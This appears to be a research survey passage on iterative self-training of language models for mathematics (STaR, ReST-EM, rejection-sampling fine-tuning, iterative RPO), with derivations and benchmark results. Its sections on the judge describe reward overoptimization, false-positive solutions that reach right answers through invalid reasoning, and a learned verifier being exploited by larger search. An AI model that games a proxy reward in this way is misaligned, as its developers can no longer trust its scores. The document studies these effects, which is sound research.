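# Repeated self-training on checkable mathematics: gains, plateaus and the role of the judge

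## What a training round is and how its judge can mislead

Repeated self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it has written itself. The model attempts a set of training problems many times, a judge sorts the attempts into good and bad, and further training makes the good ones more probable. One pass through this cycle is a round, which most papers call an iteration, and the next round starts with the improved model. Mathematics suits the method because many problems end in a single number or expression, which a program can compare with an answer key. Most other uses of language models have no such key, so the judge is usually a neural network that makes mistakes of its own.

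### The model and one round

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so the same prompt usually produces a different text each time. For any given problem, the model therefore has a distribution over solutions, many of which may be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports three problems on which a single sample from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing the tests. On the last problem, a correct program turns up about once in two hundred tries, so someone who tried only once or twice would conclude that Codex could not solve it. Self-training depends on finding such rare correct solutions.

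In mathematics a sample consists of some reasoning and then an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named such a series of intermediate steps a chain of thought, and found that large models reason much better when a prompt leads them to produce one. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, an early self-training method, describe the model accordingly. With $x$ for the problem, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the final answer,

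$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

The sum includes every chain that leads to $y$, sound or unsound, so a model can assign high probability to the right answer even when most of that probability comes from unsound chains.

In each round, the current model, $M_t$, produces $N$ solutions to each training problem, and the judge gives each solution a reward. The trainer builds a training set from the solutions and their rewards and fits the next model, $M_{t+1}$, to it. The next round begins with fresh samples from $M_{t+1}$. For example, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) draw 30 solutions per problem and use the same problems in every round, so only the solutions are new.

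### GSM8K and MATH

Much of the work on self-training in mathematics uses two public datasets. One is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all written by people, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, without writing out the steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain a serious error, so the answer key is good but not perfect.

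*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. One of the easier problems gives Tom one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and asks how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because he can pick two yellow marbles (one way) or two marbles of different colours (six ways). On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9% on the dataset, and they extrapolated that models would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%.

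That forecast did not hold. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, report that OpenAI's o1 achieved almost perfect accuracy on MATH in December 2024. They credit Gemini 1.5 Pro with taking GSM8K past 90%, roughly three years after the dataset appeared. That date looks a little late, since Pang and colleagues cite a 2023 report that gives GPT-4 92.0%. Either way, both datasets are now saturated, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the term, meaning that scores can no longer distinguish between models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) calls GSM8K a historical baseline. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but a developer may leave a benchmark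 out for reasons other than saturation.

GSM8K and MATH remain useful for comparing training methods. A researcher can take a weaker or older model that still has room to improve and test different training procedures on the same problems. A score of 80% in such an experiment is evidence about the procedure, not about what frontier systems can do.

### The judges

The simplest judge is the final-answer check, a program that extracts the answer $y$ in which a solution ends and compares it with the reference answer $y^*$:

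$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On MATH, the checking program looks for the answer inside a LaTeX box, ignores spaces, and accepts 0.5 for 1/2. Hendrycks and colleagues say their rules cover nearly all equivalent ways of writing an answer, so a correct solution occasionally gets a reward of 0.

The larger weakness is that the check covers only the final answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a solution to the marble problem counts four colours, adds three yellow marbles, and arrives at 7. The method is nonsense, but the solution receives a reward of 1 because the answer is correct. Such a solution is called a false positive. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their training solutions were false positives, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same objection to mathematics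 benchmarks that inspect only the final answer.

A learned reward model is a network that scores a response on the basis of past preferences or labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. People see two responses to one prompt, $s_w$ and $s_l$, and prefer $s_w$. The Bradley–Terry model ties such choices to scores,

$$p(s_w \succ s_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, s_w) - r(x, s_l)\big),$$

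where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer then adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A network of this sort can score an essay or a proof for which no answer key exists. It can also overrate responses unlike those in its training data, and a model that trains against it may move towards just those responses.

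Cobbe and colleagues saw something like this on GSM8K. They trained a learned judge, which they call a verifier, on labels from the final-answer check, and used it to pick one solution out of many. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved as the number of samples rose to 400, then started to decline. They suggest that the larger search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They did not train the solver against the verifier, so this only resembles what could happen over several rounds. Still, the verifier was exploitable even though its training labels came from an exact comparison.

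An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or to choose the better of two. In some schemes it is also the model being trained. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compares the two formats for predicting how capable a model is from transcripts of problems it solved. Comparing pairs gave a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.01 for scoring one transcript at a time. But when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, pairwise judges from a few months earlier underrated them. Grading solutions for training is a different task, but the same concern probably applies, because each round changes the model whose work the judge grades.

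### From rewards to training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use the rewards. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each token of an example solution more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. This means minimising $-\log M_\theta(s \mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood of solution $s$ to problem $x$. In self-training, $s$ is a sampled solution that the judge accepted, and the trainer discards rejected solutions.

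Other methods use the rejected solutions too, in the form of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. With a final-answer check, the chosen response ends in the right answer and the rejected one in a wrong answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(s_w \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(s_l \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x)}\right).$$

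$M_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen response's fraction increases relative to the rejected one's. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The derivation explains the odd-looking fractions. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The best possible model under this objective is proportional to $M_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\exp(r(x,s)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

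$$r(x,s) = \beta \log \frac{M(s \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss.

DPO fits an implicit reward (the log ratio times $\beta$) to a finite set of pairs instead of training a separate reward model. Even if an exact check makes every label correct, the implicit reward can therefore be wrong on solutions outside the data. The loss also depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected solutions, so it can fall while the chosen solution becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Pang and colleagues counter this tendency by adding a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen solution.

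### What a score measures

The same model can get different scores depending on how its answers are chosen. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one fixed solution per problem. Majority voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, samples many solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with majority voting over 40 samples, without any training in between. Comparing a greedy score from before training with a voted score from after it would therefore credit the training with gains it did not produce.

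Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of $k$ is. If each sample has probability $p$ of success on a problem, pass@k there equals $1-(1-p)^k$. For the Codex problem with $p = 0.005$, a hundred samples give a chance of about 39%. In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ samples per problem, count the $h$ correct ones, and average

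$$1 - \binom{n-h}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct, which can seem lenient when nobody knows which attempt that is. During self-training, the answer key identifies the correct attempts. With $N$ samples per problem, pass@N on the training set is the expected share of problems with at least one correct solution to learn from, unless the trainer adds solutions from elsewhere.

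### Three gaps behind a flat curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, from the gold reward, the quality one wants. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. In their experiments with learned reward models, the gold reward first rose and later declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also give a stricter definition, under which more proxy reward must strictly lower the true reward. The wider definition is useful because it includes plateaus as well as reversals, but it makes it easy to wrongly blame the judge, since test accuracy can flatten over the rounds for reasons unrelated to the judge.

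In mathematics the gold reward is a correct answer reached by valid reasoning, and the proxy is the 0 or 1 from the check. On the training problems, the two differ when invalid reasoning reaches the right answer (a false positive) or, occasionally, when the answer key is wrong. If the model trains on the solution that adds colours to marbles, it becomes more likely to count that way again. This will usually give a wrong answer on a test problem, but when it gives the right one, test accuracy counts it as correct because it relies on the same check. Someone has to read the reasoning to detect the error.

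Even if every accepted solution is valid, the model may keep improving on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K without improving on the 1,319 test problems, particularly when every round reuses the same training problems. This is overfitting, and a more accurate judge would not fix it, because the judge's verdicts on the training problems were already correct.

Pass@1 can also rise while pass@k falls. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the data, the share of test problems it solved with one guess rose almost steadily. The share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell. They attribute this to the model growing overconfident and covering fewer kinds of solution. They fine-tuned on human-written solutions, without rounds of self-training, but a loss of variety would be particularly harmful in a loop that trains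 on its own samples. Zelikman and colleagues note that their basic method stops improving once the model fails to solve any new training problems. Pass@1 then levels off even if the judge has never made a mistake.

It is an open question whether gains and plateaus differ between a final-answer check and a learned judge, and whether the judge causes any difference. One view is that an exact check prevents overoptimization, since a model can raise its reward only by getting more answers right. A second view is that gains level off for reasons unrelated to the judge, such as a fixed set of problems and a shrinking variety of solutions. A third view is that the check is itself a flawed proxy, because it rewards right answers however the model reached them.

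## STaR and ReST-EM: fine-tuning on solutions that pass the check

STaR and ReST-EM both use supervised fine-tuning only on solutions that pass the final-answer check. They differ mainly in how they treat problems the model rarely solves, and much of the possible gain from another round depends on those problems.

### How STaR works

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) needs a pretrained model, about ten worked examples, and a set of problems that have answers but need no worked solutions. In each round, the model reads the examples followed by a new problem, then continues in the same style with a chain of thought and an answer (few-shot prompting). It decodes greedily, so it makes one attempt at each problem.

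The final-answer check then removes every attempt with a wrong answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that leads to the right answer is usually better than reasoning that doesn't. According to *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), this holds in arithmetic but not in most logical reasoning tasks, where bad reasoning often leads to a right answer.

The model then retries the problems it failed, this time with the correct answer in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the model only has to supply an argument for it. If the new attempt ends in the given answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided. In the notation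 of the previous section, ordinary generation draws a chain of thought from $p(c \mid x)$, and rationalization draws from $p(c \mid x, y^*)$, where useful chains may be far more common.

Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the collected solutions, rather than the model that wrote them. Zelikman and colleagues chose this to avoid overfitting. Each round therefore builds on the previous one only through the training set. A better model solves more problems, which gives the next copy of the original model more solutions to learn from. The first round of training takes 40 gradient steps, and each later round takes 20% more than the one before. The loop ends when performance plateaus.

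### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning usually starts from an expected reward. With the final-answer check as the reward $r$, the expected reward over the training problems $x_i$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{s \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i, s)\big],$$

which is the number of training problems that the model would solve, on average, with one sample each. To find the gradient, write the expectation as a sum over all solutions and use the identity $\nabla M_\theta = M_\theta \nabla \log M_\theta$. The result is

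$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{s \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i, s)\, \nabla \log M_\theta(s \mid x_i)\big].$$

In the policy gradient, a wrong solution has reward $r = 0$ and contributes nothing, while a correct one contributes the gradient of its log-likelihood, which supervised fine-tuning also follows. So filtering solutions by answer and then fine-tuning on them resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1.

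STaR only approximates a policy-gradient method. It uses the greedy solution instead of a random sample, which makes the estimate less noisy but favours solutions the model was already likely to produce. It takes many gradient steps on one batch of solutions, although the policy-gradient formula requires fresh samples from the current model at every step. It also restarts from the original model, whereas a policy-gradient method would update the current one.

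In the formula, a problem the model never solves contributes nothing to the parameter update, which is also why STaR stalls without hints. Rationalization gets around this by drawing correct solutions from a different distribution than the one in the formula.

### What STaR achieved with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and its carry. With few-shot prompting alone, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy was 89.5%. A baseline trained on 10,000 examples without the written steps reached 76.3%.

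Rationalization helped greatly early on, raising accuracy on two-digit sums to 32% after a single round. Without it, the model generally did poorly on sums of one length until it could handle sums one digit shorter. This pattern shows how a later round can solve problems that an earlier one could not. Once the model can add two-digit numbers, it gets some three-digit sums right, and those solutions enter the next training set.

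Results on GSM8K were much weaker. GPT-J scored 3.1% with few-shot chains of thought, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the bare answers to all the training problems. STaR without rationalization reached 10.1% after 36 rounds, and a further 10 rounds with rationalization brought this to 10.7%. The 0.6-point difference is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, which is within sampling error. The last rounds also added both more training and hints, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

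Part of the difficulty is that STaR without rationalization trained on solutions to only 25.0% of the GSM8K training problems. With rationalization the share was 28.7%, but hints accounted for only 0.5% of the problems, or about 37. Hints helped more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, where they raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Arguing for one of five given options is probably easier than reconstructing the steps that lead to a number.

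The 36 rounds also required a lot of computation. By the thirtieth, training had grown to 7,912 gradient steps per round, and Zelikman and colleagues capped it there to keep the training time manageable.

### Deriving ReST-EM from a lower bound

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single greedy attempt with many random ones. On MATH, its method samples 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is, and greedy decoding corresponds to zero). The method doesn't use hints, which produced many more false positives in preliminary experiments. Zelikman and colleagues had earlier tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 with GPT-J instead of hints and got worse models, so the better choice may depend on how strong the model is.

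ReST-EM is named after ReST, an earlier method by Gulcehre and colleagues that scored translations with a learned reward, and expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical technique for fitting models with hidden variables. The EM derivation shows what a round of self-training would accomplish under ideal conditions.

Let $O = 1$ stand for the event that the model produces a good solution. With a reward of 0 or 1, its probability on problem $x$ is the model's success rate,

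$$p_\theta(O = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s M_\theta(s \mid x)\, r(x, s).$$

Training should make the logarithm of this as large as possible, but nobody can compute a sum over all possible solutions. EM therefore introduces a second distribution over solutions, $q(s \mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average, and Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives

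$$\log p_\theta(O = 1 \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\log r(x, s)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, M_\theta\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. EM raises it in two alternating steps, one for $q$ and one for the model.

In the E-step the model stays fixed at $M_t$ and $q$ changes. If $q$ gave any weight to a wrong solution, the term $\log r$ would be minus infinity, so $q$ can only cover correct solutions. Among the distributions that do, the one closest to $M_t$ is

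$$q_{t+1}(s \mid x) = \frac{r(x, s)\, M_t(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s'} r(x, s')\, M_t(s' \mid x)}.$$

This is the current model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. Sampling from it is easy, since one can draw solutions from $M_t$ and discard those that fail the check.

In the M-step, $q_{t+1}$ stays fixed and the model changes. Raising the bound now means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1} \| M_\theta)$, and this is the same as maximising the average of $\log M_\theta(s \mid x)$ over solutions from $q_{t+1}$. In other words, the M-step is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted solutions. Singh and colleagues write it as weighted maximum likelihood,

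$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim M_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, s) \log M_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

The gradient of this objective at $\theta = \theta_t$ is the policy gradient above, averaged over problems. The two methods differ after the first step, because a policy-gradient method keeps drawing new samples while the M-step keeps training on the old ones. Singh and colleagues prefer the EM version for large models because it separates sampling from training, which makes both more efficient.

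The weighted objective leaves out the denominator of $q_{t+1}$, so each problem counts in proportion to how often the model solves it. With 32 samples, a problem with an 80% success rate yields about 26 correct solutions, and one with a 5% rate yields one or two. Singh and colleagues reduce this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem. Like STaR, ReST-EM then fine-tunes the original pretrained model instead of the latest one.

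### Why a second round can help at all

After an exact E-step, the bound equals the log success rate, and an M-step cannot lower the bound. If both steps are exact, the average log success rate on the training problems therefore cannot fall from one round to the next, though it may still fall on test problems.

If the M-step is perfect, so that $M_{t+1} = q_{t+1}$, the new model writes only correct solutions to every training problem that $M_t$ had any chance of solving. A success rate of 2% rises to 100% in one round. The next E-step removes nothing, so $q_{t+2} = M_{t+1}$ and the model stops changing. Problems with a success rate of exactly zero stay unsolved however many rounds follow. Whatever later rounds achieve in practice must therefore come from imperfect M-steps or from training on one problem changing the model's answers to others.

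Finite sampling is one of them. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that 32 samples all fail is $0.98^{32}$, or about 52%. A round will therefore leave out about half of the problems that the model can sometimes solve at this rate, though each further round gives it another 32 tries.

Later rounds can also help because each round fits its training solutions imperfectly. One set of parameters has to encode solutions to thousands of problems, and training stops when the reward on validation problems stops improving. The success rate on a problem might rise from 40% to 70% in one round, leaving room for a further gain in the next.

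Transfer between problems probably matters most. Practice on solved problems can raise the success rate on unsolved ones, as it did with the longer sums in GPT-J's arithmetic training. If transfer raises the success rate on the 2% problem to 10%, the chance that all 32 samples fail drops from 52% to about 3%. All improvement on a test set also depends on transfer, since the model never trains on test problems.

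*RL-STaR* (2024) studies the same question for STaR. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property (each reasoning step depends only on the one before), repeated rounds converge to the best possible reasoner if the pretrained model is good enough. Some models don't meet this condition. For example, GPT-2, an older and smaller model, never started improving on Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic task.

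### One round with many samples

If finite sampling were the main obstacle, one round with a very large sample should do nearly as well as several rounds. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied the single-round case, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), on GSM8K in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions, then drew 100 solutions per training problem and removed those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. When several solutions to a problem used the same list of equations, they kept only one. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human-written and sampled solutions together.

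| Model | GSM8K accuracy after human solutions only (%) | After RFT (%) | Correct solutions per 100 samples | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained about 5 to 6 points, and the largest, LLaMA-33B, gained nothing. It solved its training problems 89% of the time but under 55% of the test problems, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the training set. In EM terms, the check rejected very few of its training solutions, so $q$ was almost the same as the model that produced it.

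Extra samples brought diminishing returns. With LLaMA-7B, going from 50 to 100 samples per problem raised the number of distinct solutions per problem only from 3.94 to 5.25. Keeping duplicates made little difference to accuracy, so the number of distinct solutions seems to matter more than the total number. Pooling solutions from four models helped much more, giving 12.84 distinct solutions per problem and raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. All of these solutions passed the same check. The limit was how many different solutions one model could produce, and a more accurate judge would not have raised it.

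### ReST-EM on MATH

Singh and colleagues ran up to three rounds on MATH with PaLM 2, a family of Google models. With greedy decoding, the largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41% on the test set after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Pass@k also rose for every $k$ they tried. They report gains of 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L, and read this as the opposite of the trend in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where the larger models gained less. A difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for a trend, but the larger model's gain does show that it still had room to improve, perhaps because MATH is much harder than GSM8K.

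They also compared running more rounds with collecting more data in a single round. They collected three times the usual number of solutions per problem from the base PaLM 2-L and fine-tuned once on the result. The model scored 40.3%, lower than after the second or third round.

This test almost isolates the effect of finite sampling. With 96 samples instead of 32, the chance of missing a problem with a 2% success rate falls from 52% to 14%. Three rounds of 32 samples would do no better than one round of 96 if they only gave the model more tries at the same odds. The third round's 1.6-point lead therefore suggests that the odds improved between rounds, through better fitting or transfer. But Singh and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the 1.6 points could be noise. In another of their experiments, one round on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than one round on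 2,000, which they attributed to variance in fine-tuning.

Sampling more widely does help when it produces correct solutions to new problems. PaLM 2-L found at least one correct solution to about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, and PaLM 2-S improved more when fine-tuned on those solutions than on its own. Singh and colleagues think this is because the larger model's solutions covered more problems.

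They also compared fine-tuning on model-written and human-written solutions to the 5,000 problems, using one solution per problem. The model's own solutions gave better test accuracy, which they attribute to those solutions being closer to what the model would write anyway. This fits the EM derivation, in which $q$ is a reweighted version of the model's own distribution, so a small change to the parameters may be enough to approach it.

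### Training accuracy rises while test accuracy does not

On MATH, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the training problems, as measured by the check, rose linearly with the number of rounds, but its accuracy on test problems improved only a little after the first round.

The gap was wider on code. Singh and colleagues trained on the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS, a dataset of programming problems. The judge was again a program, which ran each solution against a set of test cases. Most of the gain came in the first round. In the second, training performance rose again but performance on the held-out problems fell. Scores on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, also fell with further rounds.

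This reversal occurred without a learned reward model or an LLM judge. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, noting that APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Another possible explanation is that the test cases were too weak and the model learned to pass them with faulty programs. That seems less likely, because the held-out APPS problems also use test cases, and a general ability to pass weak tests should have raised the held-out score. Nobody checked this directly. A run on a larger set of programming problems, with the same judge and number of rounds, would have been a good test.

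The APPS result counts as overoptimization in the wide sense, but a faulty judge is not necessarily the cause, since the programs may well have been correct solutions to the training problems.

### Restarting from the original model or continuing

Both STaR and ReST-EM restart from the pretrained model in every round. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the previous round's model, training a smaller PaLM 2 model on APPS. Performance on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval. They conclude that restarting limits how far the model drifts towards one task.

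In contrast, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that continuing from the latest model raised STaR's average accuracy across all their experiments from 73.6% to 79.0%. Much of this gain came from a single dataset of causal reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. On GSM8K, it rose only from 76.0% to 77.0%. Both findings can be true, because Koh and colleagues measured accuracy on the task they trained for, while the advantage Singh and colleagues found was on a task they had not trained for.

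### Later reruns

Koh and colleagues also give a newer comparison of the methods on GSM8K, using Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model good at mathematics for its size. They turned rationalization off because it made the mathematics results worse. STaR peaked at 76.0% in the fourth round, whereas GPT-J needed 36 rounds. ReST-EM, with 11 samples per problem, peaked at 77.0% in the second round but used more than five times as much computation.

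The STaR model that scored 76.0% in the fourth round had trained on only about 550 solutions. Koh and colleagues kept the original schedule, which allows 320 solutions in the first round and 20% more in each round after it, and every round restarts from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning the same model on only the final answers from the whole training set gave 61.0%. Those 550 or so solutions can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, and they probably helped it make better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

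Four methods in this comparison peaked at 77.0%: ReST-EM, STaR with continued training, that version of STaR with more samples per problem, and AdaSTaR, Koh and colleagues' own method. AdaSTaR gives priority to the problems that the model has trained on least. The imbalance it addresses is persistent, since averaged over six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. Yet correcting it did not raise the peak on GSM8K. The exact tie is partly luck, but it suggests a ceiling that does not depend much on how the trainer selects and weights the solutions. All four methods used the same base model, problems and final-answer check, so the comparison cannot show which of these sets the ceiling.

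No STaR-type method improved the GSM8K results of Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size that is weaker at mathematics. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the task being too hard for the model, much as addition was for GPT-2.

How many rounds the gains last also depends on how a round is defined. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *B-STaR* that earlier self-training methods saturate after three to five rounds. They ran nine shorter rounds on MATH with Mistral-7B, an open model. Each round took 500 gradient steps and continued from the latest model. Accuracy rose well above that of a model fine-tuned on the human solutions, but the gains shrank in later rounds.

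## Iterative reasoning preference optimization: training on right and wrong solutions

STaR and ReST-EM discard every solution that fails the final-answer check, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten learns nothing from 90% of its samples on that problem. Iterative reasoning preference optimization (iterative RPO), which Pang and colleagues developed, also uses the wrong solutions. It relies on the same check, but trains the model to make right solutions more probable than wrong solutions to the same problem.

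### One round

The check sorts the current model's $N$ solutions to each training problem into a right set and a wrong set. The trainer pairs the first right solution with the first wrong one, the second with the second, and so on, until it has $K$ pairs. If one set runs out, the trainer starts that set again from the beginning. With $K = 10$, a problem with 3 right and 27 wrong solutions yields ten pairs in which each right solution appears three or four times, always with a different wrong one.

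A problem drops out of the round if it has no right solutions or no wrong ones. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the right solutions, so every problem had at least one, and the model did not learn only from its own text. They added nothing to the wrong solutions, so there are fewer usable pairs as the model improves. After the second round they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

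Training then continues from the current model, $M_t$, whereas STaR and ReST-EM restart from the pretrained one. A frozen copy of $M_t$ is also the reference model for DPO. Each round uses only the pairs from its own samples.

### The loss

For a right solution $s_w$ and a wrong solution $s_l$ to problem $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(s_w \mid x)}{M_t(s_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(s_l \mid x)}{M_t(s_l \mid x)}\right) - \alpha\, \frac{\log M_\theta(s_w \mid x)}{|s_w|}.$$

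The first term is the DPO loss with $M_t$ as the reference. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of the two solutions. When a round begins, $M_\theta$ equals $M_t$, so both fractions are 1 and every margin is zero. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight, even if the model already gives the right solution far more probability than the wrong one.

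The second term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right solution, divided by its length in tokens, $|s_w|$, so that long solutions don't count for more than short ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. Pang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.

The DPO term has no minimum at any finite margin. The check always ranks the right solution above the wrong one, and in the Bradley–Terry model a preference that never fails corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. More training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the margin, so each round needs another stopping rule. "Iterative reasoning preference optimization" caps each round at 5,000 steps and chooses the exact number by accuracy on 1,000 held-out training problems.

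### One pair with invented numbers

Suppose both solutions are 100 tokens long, and $M_t$ gives the right one a log-probability of −60 and the wrong one −62. The table compares two changes that training could make, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| | Log-probability, right | Log-probability, wrong | Margin | DPO loss | NLL term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | −60 | −62 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 1.293 |
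| Update A | −70 | −112 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.718 |
| Update B | −50 | −92 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.518 |

Update A makes the right solution $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less probable than before. The DPO loss still falls almost to zero, because the wrong solution's probability falls by a much larger factor. Update B makes the right solution about 22,000 times more probable but gives exactly the same DPO loss, so the DPO loss alone does not favor B over A.

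With the NLL term, B has the lower total. The term doesn't rule out A, whose total is still well below the starting value, but it keeps training the model on right solutions late in the round, after the DPO loss has almost stopped doing so. Raising the right solution's log-probability by 1 lowers the DPO loss by roughly $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and lowers the NLL term by $\alpha/|s_w|$, which is 0.01 here. At the start of the round the DPO loss contributes 0.05, five times as much as the NLL term. Past a margin of about 2.2 the NLL term contributes more, and at a margin of 4 the DPO loss contributes less than 0.002.

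### Results with Llama-2-70B-chat

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-chat, an open Meta model tuned for dialogue. They ran four rounds on GSM8K with 30 solutions per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They also ran three rounds on MATH, with 20 solutions per problem and about 75,000 pairs, and three rounds on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

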